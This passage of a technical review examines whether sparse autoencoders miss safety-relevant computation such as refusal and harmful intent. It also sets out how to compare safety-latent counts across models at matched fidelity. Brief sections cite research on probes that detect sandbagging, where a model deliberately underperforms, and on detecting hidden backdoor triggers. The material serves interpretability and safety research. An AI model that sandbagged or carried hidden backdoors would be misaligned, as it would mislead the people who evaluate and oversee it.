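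## Could the residual hide safety-relevant computation?

The SAE residual could hide safety-relevant computation, but no published experiment seems to demonstrate a case. A demonstration would need to show that safety-relevant information is decodable from the residual, that it is missing from the reconstruction, and that the subject model uses the part in the residual. Studies so far have established one or two of these at a time, mostly for behaviour unrelated to safety.

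### Decodable, missing and used

Researchers test whether information is decodable by training a probe, a simple classifier that usually takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries. To look for harmful intent in the residuals, a researcher would train a probe on residuals from harmful and harmless prompts, then test it on those from new prompts. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

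A high probe score on the residual proves little by itself, because an imperfect reconstruction leaves some of almost everything in the residual. Suppose a latent for harmful intent always reconstructs it at 90% of its true strength. The other 10% stays in the residual and always points in the same direction, so a probe might find it easily even though the reconstruction contains the same information. This kind of error is realistic, since Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activation vectors.

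To find out whether information is missing, the researcher has to train two more probes, one on the reconstructions and one on the original activations. They have to be trained separately because the reconstruction may keep the information in a slightly different direction. If the reconstruction probe does clearly worse than the activation probe, the autoencoder has lost information that was easy to read from the original activations.

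A linear probe allows one more check. If $w$ is the activation probe's vector of weights and $r$ is the residual, then

$$w^\top x = w^\top \hat{x} + w^\top r$$

so the probe's score on each prompt splits exactly into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the residual. If harmful prompts score 10 points higher than harmless ones on average, and 3 of those points come from the residual, the probe gets 30% of its signal there. A different probe might give a different split, because many directions can separate the same prompts equally well.

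Probes cannot show that the model uses the information. For that, the researcher has to change the residual and watch the model's behaviour. One option is to keep a harmful prompt's reconstruction and add the residual from a similar but harmless prompt:

$$x' = \hat{x}_{\text{harmful}} + r_{\text{harmless}}$$

If the model complies after the swap instead of refusing, the original residual contributed to the refusal. Swapping is better than deleting the residual because deletion gives later layers an activation unlike those they normally receive. But neither method cancels the autoencoder's mistakes, so the researcher should compare the result with a swap between two harmful prompts.

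| Question | Experiment | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information decodable from the residual? | Train a probe on residuals and test it on new kinds of prompt | Shuffled labels, and probes that see only length, norm or word counts |
| Is it missing from the reconstruction? | Train the same kind of probe on reconstructions and on activations | Equal training data and tuning, and several autoencoder seeds |
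| Does the model use it? | Swap residuals between harmful and harmless prompts | Swaps between two harmful prompts, and random changes of the same size |

All three findings have to concern the same information. The latent that reconstructs harmful intent at 90% strength would pass the first test. It might also pass the third, because a swap would slightly weaken the signal, even though no information would be missing.

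### Equal error, different readouts

Two autoencoders with the same reconstruction fidelity can lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, from July 2026, demonstrates this with two activations in two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Autoencoder 1 reconstructs the first activation as (1.5, 0) and the second exactly. Autoencoder 2 reconstructs the first exactly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per activation.

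The paper uses ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum to a target while penalising large weights, to measure what survives reconstruction. If the target is 1 for one activation and 0 for the other, the first activation's reconstruction has length $t$, and the penalty is $\lambda$, then the fitted prediction is $t^2/(t^2 + 2\lambda)$. The table gives the predictions for $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Target | From the original activations | From autoencoder 1 | From autoencoder 2 |
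|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the first activation only | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 for the second activation only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Each autoencoder preserves the readout that the other distorts. The distortion here is mild, but it could be more severe. If autoencoder 1 replaced the first activation with zeros and autoencoder 2 did the same to the second, their errors and sparsity would still be equal. If the first coordinate represented harmful intent and the second French text, a researcher matching on fidelity would accept the pair even though one autoencoder had lost all information about harmful intent.

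The paper also explains why training on squared error drops weak directions first, even if they are still fairly easy to read. In a simplified setting without sparsity, leaving out a direction with total squared strength $s$ adds $s$ to the squared error but only $\left(s/(s + n\lambda)\right)^2$ to the distortion of readouts, where $n$ is the number of activations. With $n\lambda = 1$, leaving out a direction of strength 100 adds 100 times as much squared error as leaving out one of strength 1, but only about four times as much readout distortion.

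To test this on GPT-2 small, the paper adds readout distortion to the training loss. It compares three pairs of autoencoders at layer 8, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 31. The new loss cut readout distortion by 10.6% to 11.4%, while reconstruction error changed by at most 0.3%. Distortion clearly fell for about two-thirds of the random targets and clearly rose for almost a tenth. Readouts can therefore differ at nearly equal fidelity in a real model, though the average difference was modest. The targets were arbitrary labels on groups of 128 tokens, so the effect on a particular concept such as refusal could be larger or smaller.

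Information can evidently become easier for a probe to read without becoming more useful to the model. The new autoencoders gave better readouts, and when spliced into GPT-2, they changed its output probabilities on web text 1% to 3% less than the ordinary ones did. But GPT-2's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new autoencoders on a test where it must complete a sentence with the right one of two names.

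In related work on deception, Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activations from role-played deception and tested them on other kinds of deception. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the AUROC was only 0.61. It rose to 0.83 when they restricted the probe to about 14 of the 100 largest principal components, chosen using labelled sandbagging examples. The same number of components chosen by variance did far worse.

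This is evidence that variance poorly predicts which directions matter for detecting deception. All the components were among the 100 largest, which an autoencoder probably reconstructs fairly well, so the result is not evidence about residuals. Yoo and Skapars also did not test whether the model uses these components.

### Memorised documents

The clearest case of information being easier to find in the residual concerns privacy. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests whether a detector can tell that a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into its reconstruction and its residual and trained detectors on both. In controlled experiments on Pythia, detection from the reconstruction was weaker, and the residual contained much of the lost signal. Detection worked better from the residual than from the reconstruction in all ten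 combinations of model and autoencoder tested, across six model families.

The controls are good. Differences in norm, length or word counts did not account for the pattern, and a test with shuffled labels showed that chance did not either. The study therefore answers the first question well and much of the second, but it does not show that the models use the signal.

Refusal may not behave the same way. Memorising one document probably leaves a trace specific to that document, so an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a latent for it. If the autoencoder was trained before the fine-tuning, it could not have learned the trace at all. Refusal recurs across many chats, so an autoencoder trained on chat text has far more opportunity to learn it. The study gives good support to a narrower warning, that editing latents to remove evidence of training data may leave that evidence in the residual.

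### Probes for harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best available comparison for a safety-related concept. They trained probes at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful requests. The training set had about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to stop the model refusing. Probes on the original activations were almost perfect (AUROC above 0.999) even on a further 3,850 prompts that came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks.

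The table shows how much AUROC fell when they trained the probe on reconstructions instead.

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Other datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions kept nearly all the information the probe used on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the chance of ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one rose from under 0.1% to about 5%. An error rate of that size can matter a lot in practice. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94, equivalent to a 6% chance of the same error, that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when it was set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

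The loss on unfamiliar prompts has at least two possible causes. The autoencoder may reconstruct such prompts badly. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that text unlike the training data often has a larger reconstruction error. Alternatively, the reconstruction probe may have learned a different direction that fitted the training prompts but did not generalize to unfamiliar ones. Applying the activation probe unchanged to the reconstructions and residuals would help to separate these causes.

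Spurious clues are a constant problem in such tests. By looking at latents, Smith and colleagues found that only their harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks. They cleaned the data before running the comparison. A researcher who probes residuals would need to take the same precaution.

Smith and colleagues compared activations with reconstructions but did not report a probe on the residual. They cite work by Apollo Research in which probes on activations detected deception better than probes on latents. No one seems to have published a three-way comparison like the one in the memorisation study for harmful intent or deception.

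The results for latents are worse than those for full reconstructions. Probes that used a single latent could not fit even the training prompts well, and probes with up to 50 latents still did worse than activation probes on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have missed the concept or learned it badly, or that the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. In the last case, the low number of matching latents would accurately reflect the model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* found a stable direction for harmful intent in 12 models, but cautions that a probe's direction need not be a single feature that the model uses.

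### Error nodes

Attribution graphs give some evidence on whether models use the residual. An attribution graph traces how active latents influence each other and the output on a single prompt. It represents what the dictionary fails to reconstruct as error nodes. These influence other nodes but have no inputs, so the graph can't be used to trace where their contents came from.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses two scores for how much of the graph bypasses error nodes. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or the original tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of paths from input to output that run only through latents. Replacement is usually the stricter test. If 80% of the influence at each step comes through latents, only about half of the influence along a three-step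 path comes through latents at every step.

These scores are more relevant to safety than FVU because they measure influence on the output. A low score is still ambiguous. Error nodes, like the nonlinear part of the residual, may consist largely of mistakes the autoencoder introduced, which can strongly affect the output without carrying any information of their own.

One of Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close to a safety-relevant case. The prompt, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, asked for a macro that searches for passwords, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. But refusal-related latents were active where the model's reply began. A count of refusal latents would have included these but missed whatever led to them. The graph used transcoders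 rather than SAEs, but the problem is the same.

### What residuals do in one circuit

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people new to the field, studied a grammatical behaviour in more detail. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope autoencoders and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which must continue with a plural verb like "go". Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. The team scored each altered version of the model by its faithfulness:

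$$F = \frac{m_{\text{altered}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{empty}}}$$

where "empty" means a model with every node replaced by its average. A score of 1 means that the alteration did no damage, and 0 that it removed everything specific to the sentence.

When the team replaced the residuals at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then kept those averages but restored the original values of about 25 important latents at layers 18 and 19, which brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85. Swapping residuals between singular and plural sentences also moved the model towards the other verb. This is good evidence that the residuals carried information about the subject and that the model used it.

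The recovery is just as important, because it suggests that most of this information later reached latents. A researcher looking for the plural subject could miss it in a middle layer but would probably find it at layer 18. The team had guessed that a feature might be built up over several layers, with the early stages left in the residual because no latent fits them yet. Their results are consistent with this, but it is also possible that the earlier dictionaries missed ordinary features.

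The team acknowledges the experiment's limits. Restoring latents by hand shows that they are enough to produce most of the behaviour, but doesn't show that the model normally uses only that route. Models can also compensate for removed parts, which makes the effect of each removal hard to interpret. The team kept only the third of sentences on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb, because the score is erratic on the rest. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on refusals.

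### Autoencoders for rare concepts

If a safety-related feature is in the residual because it is rare, widening the dictionary is an inefficient way to find it. *Domain Specific SAEs* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The alternative is to train an autoencoder on text in which the concept is common.

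*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes a recipe for this. It searches a large collection for text similar to a few examples from the domain, then trains on that text with a loss that emphasises badly reconstructed tokens. This is called tilted risk minimisation. Instead of averaging the loss $\ell$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\tau \ell}\right]$$

where a larger $\tau$ gives more weight to large losses. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a loss of 10 and the others have a loss of 1. With ordinary averaging, the rare token has 0.1% of the influence on training. With $\tau = 1$, it has 89%.

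The specialised autoencoders captured more of their domains' rare concepts than general ones did. But an autoencoder with all its latents in one domain will probably also split that domain's features more finely, so counting the extra latents would overstate how many features the general autoencoder missed.

How well an autoencoder captures refusal seems to depend heavily on the text it was trained on. Chat models have a "refusal direction" in their activations, and altering activations along it changes whether the model refuses. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that an autoencoder trained on the Pile, a general collection of text, could not reconstruct this direction with a few latents. One trained on chats reconstructed it more accurately with fewer latents, and had clearer refusal latents. The training text mattered more than the model, since autoencoders trained on chat text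 for the base model did better than autoencoders trained on the Pile for the chat model.

The post offers two possible explanations for the failure. The dictionary may have lacked the relevant concepts, or it may have split them across many latents. Only the first would leave refusal in the residual. In the second case, the reconstruction would contain refusal, but a researcher might not find a latent that looked like it.

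A researcher can't separate these explanations by running the refusal direction through the autoencoder. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* finds that this gives misleading results for directions used to control a model's behaviour. Such a direction is unlike the activations the autoencoder was trained on, and it can include a negative amount of a concept, which latents cannot represent because their values are never negative. A direction that partly means "less willing to help" could therefore seem to be missing because the autoencoder cannot represent that part. Comparing the reconstructed activations from real harmful and harmless prompts avoids both problems.

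### Traces in the latents

An important behaviour is unlikely to stay in the residual at every layer, which is the strongest reason for optimism about counts. To refuse a request, for example, a model has to recognise it, select refusal as the response and produce suitable words. In both the grammar experiment and the password example, latents captured the result of a computation even though part of that computation was in the residual.

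In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on base models to the chat versions of the same models. Some latents had begun to activate on harmful instructions, and interventions confirmed that they helped produce refusals. An autoencoder can therefore capture part of a safety behaviour that was absent from the model it was trained on. However, a researcher who relied on labels written for the base model would miss these latents when counting safety-relevant ones.

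Traces of this kind are evidence that a model has some refusal machinery. They are less useful for comparing how much two models have, because each count still omits whatever the autoencoder left in the residual.

### Presence and absence

Finding a suitable latent is much stronger evidence that a model has a feature than failing to find one is that it doesn't. Let $c$ be the chance that a search finds a suitable latent if the model has the feature, and $f$ the chance that it finds one if the model doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a successful search multiplies the odds that the feature exists by $c/f$, and a failed one multiplies them by $(1-c)/(1-f)$. The table uses even prior odds and $f = 5\%$.

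| Chance of finding the feature if it exists | Probability it exists after a successful search | Probability it exists after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83% | 44% |
| 50% | 91% | 34% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |

A failed search is informative only if $c$ is high, and nobody can measure $c$ directly in a real model. $c$ can't be inferred from fidelity either, because fidelity weights features by frequency and size. Keeping $f$ low is easier, because a researcher can check a candidate latent on varied text and test whether changing its value affects refusals.

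Even a latent in the dictionary can appear absent if it narrowly misses a TopK autoencoder's cutoff. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how easily latents cross the cutoff, using five public pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers of Pythia models. Switching off one active latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, and reducing one by a tenth did so in 19% to 25%. With $k = 16$, a refusal latent that usually ranks seventeenth would be inactive on most refusals and might never be counted.

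Failed searches are more persuasive if the behaviour should involve many features. If a model had ten refusal features and a search had an independent 50% chance of finding each, it would miss all ten about once in 1,000 searches. But the misses are unlikely to be independent. An autoencoder trained on web pages could miss all ten because those pages contained few refusals, and one trained on an early layer could miss them because the model computes them later.

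Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody specified than to detecting known ones. For a known concept such as harmful intent, a probe on the full activations is the better test, because the activations include whatever the autoencoder left out. If the probe succeeds where the search for latents found none, the information is in the model and either the dictionary or the search missed it.

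## How should a matched comparison be run?

A matched comparison is most informative when the researcher trains several autoencoders on each model and compares the counts at several shared levels of fidelity. The researcher can then report the ratio of counts, with its uncertainty, at each level and for each measure. A single pair of autoencoders isn't enough to tell whether the ranking depends on the fidelity level or on the measure, and sometimes it depends on both.

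### Site, text and tokens

Before training anything, the researcher chooses the settings that will be the same for both models: the kind of site (such as the residual stream), its depth, the training text, the passage length and the rule for dropping extreme tokens.

Depth is the hardest of these to fix, because models differ in where their safety-related latents are most informative. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) searched every layer of three chat models for latents that predict whether the model's reply will be harmful. For English prompts, these latents were most informative at layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 40 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. A comparison at only the middle layer would be close to Llama's peak but far from Gemma's. It is safer to count at three or more depths and report each count.

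### Training the autoencoders

Each model needs autoencoders of the same design at several widths and L0 values. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, recommends covering L0 values from 20 to 200 because many scores depend strongly on sparsity.

TopK designs make this easy, since the researcher sets L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, the same penalty weight has different effects in different models. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) found that typical activation size differed up to 34-fold across six models, so two of them needed larger penalty weights.

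Using a wider dictionary or a higher L0 can reach the same fidelity target, but the two affect the feature count differently. The researcher should therefore run the comparison twice, once with L0 equal in both models and width varying, and once with width equal and L0 varying. If the two runs give different ratios, the count depends on how the autoencoders reached the target.

Training should continue until variance explained, ΔCE and the count all stop changing. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their scores made most of their gains in the first 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run, but they caution that small later gains can still matter, especially for wide dictionaries.

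### Curves and targets

The researcher then plots fidelity against width for each model and marks the range of fidelity that both models reach. Fidelity targets should lie inside this range, since the count at a target outside it would have to be extrapolated for at least one model.

The most careful way to hit a target is to read the required width off the curve and train a new autoencoder there. A cheaper way is to count latents in the autoencoders already trained and interpolate. If two neighbouring autoencoders have fidelities $F_1$ and $F_2$ and counts $N_1$ and $N_2$, the estimated count at target $\varphi$ is

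$$\ln N(\varphi) = \ln N_1 + \frac{\varphi - F_1}{F_2 - F_1}\,\bigl(\ln N_2 - \ln N_1\bigr)$$

Logarithms suit counts that grow by a roughly constant factor with each step in fidelity.

Interpolating to find a matching width fails when variance explained barely changes with width. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies two models that encode the Earth's surface, increasing the width from 512 to 2,048 at an L0 of 16 changed variance explained by less than 0.01, as did changing the random seed. In such cases, dictionaries of very different widths meet the same target, so the researcher should fix the width and vary L0.

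### One counting rule

A matched comparison must use the same rule to identify safety-related latents in every dictionary. Current methods vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) has a language model rate each latent's relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) picks the latents that respond most to profane prompts and then filters them by hand, which it describes as normal in the field, though it calls for methods that scale better. Hand filtering is risky in a comparison because a person who knows which model a latent came from may judge it differently.

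Even a consistent rule can favour the wider dictionary. If a rule wrongly accepts one irrelevant latent in 1,000, it adds about 16 false latents to a dictionary of 16,384 and about 66 to one of 65,536. When the true counts are around 100, this difference could decide the ranking. To correct for it, people have to check random samples of both accepted and rejected latents from each dictionary, without knowing which model each latent came from. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked only the latents their language model had accepted as relevant to toxicity. Two annotators agreed that 84% of these were relevant and that 5% were not, but the check couldn't show how many relevant latents the language model had rejected.

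Also counting latents for an unrelated topic, such as cooking, provides a useful control. If one model leads by the same ratio on cooking latents as on refusal latents, its lead isn't specific to safety.

### An example in which the ranking reverses

In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains autoencoders of three widths on each of two models, keeping L0 the same throughout, and counts the refusal latents in each autoencoder.

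| Dictionary | A: FVE | A: ΔCE | A: count | B: FVE | B: ΔCE | B: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.70 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Middle | 0.78 | 0.18 | 90 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 100 |
| Wide | 0.84 | 0.10 | 180 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 170 |

Both models reach FVE values from 0.78 to 0.84 and ΔCE values from 0.18 to 0.30. The next table compares the counts at both ends of each range and at the midpoint, where the counts are interpolated.

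| Matched at | A's count | B's count | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVE 0.78 | 90 | 50 | 1.8 |
| FVE 0.81 | 127 | 71 | 1.8 |
| FVE 0.84 | 180 | 100 | 1.8 |
| ΔCE 0.30 | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| ΔCE 0.24 | 60 | 130 | 0.46 |
| ΔCE 0.18 | 90 | 170 | 0.53 |

A has almost twice as many refusal latents as B when matched on variance explained, and about half as many when matched on loss. If the two sets of dictionaries had the same three widths, matching on width would give ratios of 0.80, 0.90 and 1.06, close to a tie.

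The ranking reverses because matching on one measure leaves a large gap on the other. At an FVE of 0.84, splicing raises B's loss by three times as much as A's. At a ΔCE of 0.18, B's autoencoder explains 88% of the variance and A's only 78%. Each time, the model with the better score on the unmatched measure has more latents, as one would expect if a wider dictionary improves both scores and raises the count. Two researchers who each reported only one measure would confidently publish opposite rankings if they chose different measures.

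Reporting several targets reveals trends that a single match point would hide. When matched on loss, A's count rises from 40% to 53% of B's as the target gets stricter, so B's lead might shrink further in wider dictionaries. If two count curves crossed, the choice of target would determine which count was higher.

Sometimes a better measure resolves the conflict. Suppose that the first principal component holds half of B's variance and almost none of A's, and that B's autoencoders reconstruct it almost perfectly. B's wide dictionary would then explain only 76% of the variance as measured by Delisle and Tan's content FVU. A would reach 76% with about 74 refusal latents, against B's 170, so B would now have more refusal latents under both kinds of match. If the intact models differ in loss, the researcher should also match on the compute-equivalent. If the two measures still give conflicting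 results after these corrections, the data do not establish which model has more refusal latents.

### Seeds and uncertainty

The researcher should repeat the training with several random seeds and report the spread in the ratio. Let $R$ be the ratio of the two average counts, $\bar N_A$ and $\bar N_B$, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the standard deviations of the counts across seeds, and let $n$ be the number of seeds per model. Then approximately

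$$\text{SE}(\ln R) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_A^2}{\bar N_A^2} + \frac{s_B^2}{\bar N_B^2}\right)}$$

and a 95% interval runs from $R\,e^{-t\,\text{SE}}$ to $R\,e^{t\,\text{SE}}$, where $t$ is about 2.3 for five seeds per model. If counts in the example vary by 10% between seeds, the ratio at an FVE of 0.84 is 1.8, with an interval from 1.56 to 2.08. The ratio at a ΔCE of 0.18 is 0.53, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.61. Both intervals exclude a tie, on opposite sides, so more seeds wouldn't settle the disagreement between the measures.

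Small mismatches in fidelity add to the error. Between FVEs of 0.78 and 0.84, both counts double, so a mismatch of 0.01 changes a count by about 12%. The tolerance for a match should therefore depend on how steeply the count rises with FVE.

These seeds affect only the autoencoders. If a subject model has two versions that differ only in the model's training seed, comparing them would show how large a ratio can arise between models built the same way.

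### Fidelity on safety-relevant text

Two autoencoders matched on general text may still differ on the text being studied. Both could explain 84% of the variance on web pages, while one explains 80% on harmful requests and refusals and the other explains 60%. The second would probably miss more refusal features. O'Neill and colleagues' medical autoencoders beat general ones on medical text at every L0 tested, which suggests that such gaps are realistic.

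The researcher should therefore compute both measures again on a shared set of harmful prompts and refusals. FVE divides the squared error by the variance, so it can change even when the error doesn't. If the squared error is 20 everywhere and the variance is 125 on general text but 80 on refusals, FVE falls from 0.84 to 0.75. Reporting the raw squared error as well keeps readers from mistaking this drop for a less accurate reconstruction.

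The most relevant tokens for measuring loss are the first few of the model's reply, where it begins to refuse or comply. It also helps to have the spliced model answer the prompts and compare its refusal rate with the intact model's. A large drop means the autoencoder has lost or distorted something refusal depends on, and probes on the SAE residual can help find it.

### Cheaper curves

Training with three widths, four values of $k$ and five seeds for each of two models takes 120 runs. Using autoencoders that each work at all four values of $k$ would cut this to 30.

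Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, propose such a design, called HierarchicalTopK. It learns to reconstruct each activation not only from its $k$ strongest latents but also from the strongest one, the strongest two, and so on, and training minimises the average error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2$$

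Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents. They trained one such autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, with 65,536 latents and $k$ up to 128. It explained at least as much variance as separate autoencoders trained for $k = 32$, 64 and 128, and each training step took about 1% longer than with their fastest TopK code.

Lowering $k$ in an ordinary TopK autoencoder is not a good substitute. Balagansky and colleagues found that many latents then activated less than once in 100,000 tokens, so a count of refusal latents could fall for reasons unrelated to the subject model. HierarchicalTopK kept more latents active.

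The method saves training runs only across sparsity levels, so the researcher still has to train a separate dictionary for each width. All the points on one curve come from the same dictionary, so an unlucky seed affects them all. The evidence comes from one language model, but a matched comparison needs the method to work equally well on two.

Matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, is another way to vary sparsity after training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes that an extra step never increases the error. But matching pursuit autoencoders recovered known features poorly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, so a count based on them would be doubtful.

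### Comparing whole curves

Most researchers who compare autoencoders plot fidelity against L0 and look at the whole curve. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, compares two training methods at equal L0 within each of two subject models. When comparing two subject models, researchers can use these curves to see which is harder to reconstruct and whether that depends on sparsity, without choosing a target. But the curves don't include the number of safety-related latents, and Karvonen and colleagues regard them as "necessary but not sufficient" even for judging autoencoders. Researchers can add a plot of that number against each fidelity measure for both models, then read the counts at the match points from it.

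### Description length

Description length offers a principled way to choose between a wide dictionary and a high L0 when both reach the same target. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an autoencoder as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder, which contains the dictionary, once, and then a short message for each token. For each active latent, the message has to name the latent and give its value. With a dictionary of $D$ latents and $B$ bits per value, the length per token is at most about

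$$\text{DL} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The best autoencoder is the one with the shortest message among those whose error or loss increase is below a fixed tolerance. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, 7-bit values give 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activation values would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible 128-token passage. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits, so the ordinary autoencoder's message is still shorter, but by much less.

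An experiment on handwritten digits shows why the choice among autoencoders with equal error matters for counting features. Wide, very sparse autoencoders learned latents resembling whole digits, while narrow, dense ones learned small fragments. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description learned latents resembling pen strokes.

Minimizing description length can also discourage feature splitting. Suppose two features are each present 10% of the time. An autoencoder can have one latent for each, or three latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-latent option always has a lower L0. If the features are independent, though, specifying which latents are active takes 0.95 bits with three latents and 0.94 with two, so two latents give the shorter description. If the features occur together 8% of the time, three latents take only 0.69 bits, so splitting gives the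 shorter description.

In large dictionaries, the formula may still favour splitting. By Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, an autoencoder with 131,072 latents and $k = 256$ has the same FVU as one with 16.8 million latents and $k = 32$. With 7-bit values, the first needs 6,144 bits per token and the second needs 992. The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which are negligible when spread over enough text but are far more numerous for the second autoencoder. Description length is therefore a useful tie-breaker among similar autoencoders, but it is still necessary to report how the count changes with width.

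### Direct tests of named concepts

Instead of counting latents, a researcher can test whether each dictionary isolates concepts from a fixed list. SAEBench contains several such tests. In sparse probing, the researcher finds the few latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on those latents alone. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researcher switches off the latents for one concept and checks whether classifiers for other concepts still work.

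For a comparison of safety features, the list might contain 50 concepts, such as self-harm, phishing and refusal. The test would count how many concepts each dictionary isolates, so a concept split over ten latents would count only once. This is an advantage over counting latents, but the test can't find unlisted concepts, and an autoencoder with low fidelity would still tend to fail to isolate more of the listed ones.

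Chanin audited the suite and concluded that researchers should not use TPP or a related test, spurious correlation removal (SCR). Some TPP scores got worse as the autoencoder trained, and one version varied by 23% between repeated runs on the same autoencoder. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. When it used five latents per concept, an accuracy difference of 0.008 was enough to tell two autoencoders apart. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated similar autoencoders, and four of those measured reconstruction.

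Comparing autoencoders across models is harder still. In a March 2025 update to their post about the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of their tests are meant for comparing autoencoders on the same model. For example, if a model represents a concept weakly, a classifier for that concept starts with lower accuracy, so its accuracy can fall less when the researcher switches off latents. They also found that Matryoshka autoencoders did well on SCR in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M, and suggest that the smaller model represents the tested concepts less robustly. Since Chanin found SCR unreliable, some of that difference may be noise. For a fairer comparison, researchers could first train a classifier on each model's full activations, then measure how close the best few latents come to its accuracy.

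### Published counts

Only one published study seems to have compared the number of safety-related latents across models, and it does not appear to have matched fidelity. Li and colleagues compared toxicity-related latents in Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They describe one autoencoder recipe, with 65,536 latents and 20 active, and took activations from halfway through each model. A language model labelled each latent's relevance to toxicity as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". Mistral had the most latents in each category except "No", and Qwen had the fewest labelled "Yes". They think this is because safety training suppresses toxic features most strongly in Qwen and least in Mistral.

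That explanation is weakly supported. Equal width and L0 can give very different fidelity in different models, and they report reconstruction losses only for Llama. It is also unclear what they counted, since they describe the latents as activated in the text but as missing from a starting dataset in the figure. If they counted missing latents, a low count could mean that the dataset already covered Qwen's toxicity latents well.

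Their other results suggest a different explanation, that Qwen's autoencoder may have missed or blurred some of the model's toxicity features. Before they added synthetic training data, toxicity classifiers built on the three models ranked in the opposite order to the counts of explicitly toxic latents, with Qwen best and Mistral worst. So Qwen seems to have had the most usable information about toxicity despite having the fewest such latents. Training data designed around Llama's latents also improved the Qwen classifier more than data designed around Qwen's own. A comparison at matched fidelity would help to test this explanation.

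Other studies of several models fix the number of latents in advance, so they can't produce a count. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It uses public autoencoders for six models, with widths from about 16,000 to 131,000, and keeps the ten latents that changed most.

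Upadhyaya and Sikdar kept the top five latents per layer and compared their directions. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, safety latents pointed in similar directions to latents that identify the language of the prompt, but in Gemma the two kinds stayed largely separate. They conclude that the models organise safety differently. But they trained BatchTopK autoencoders for Llama and Qwen and used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU ones for Gemma, so the difference could come from the autoencoders.
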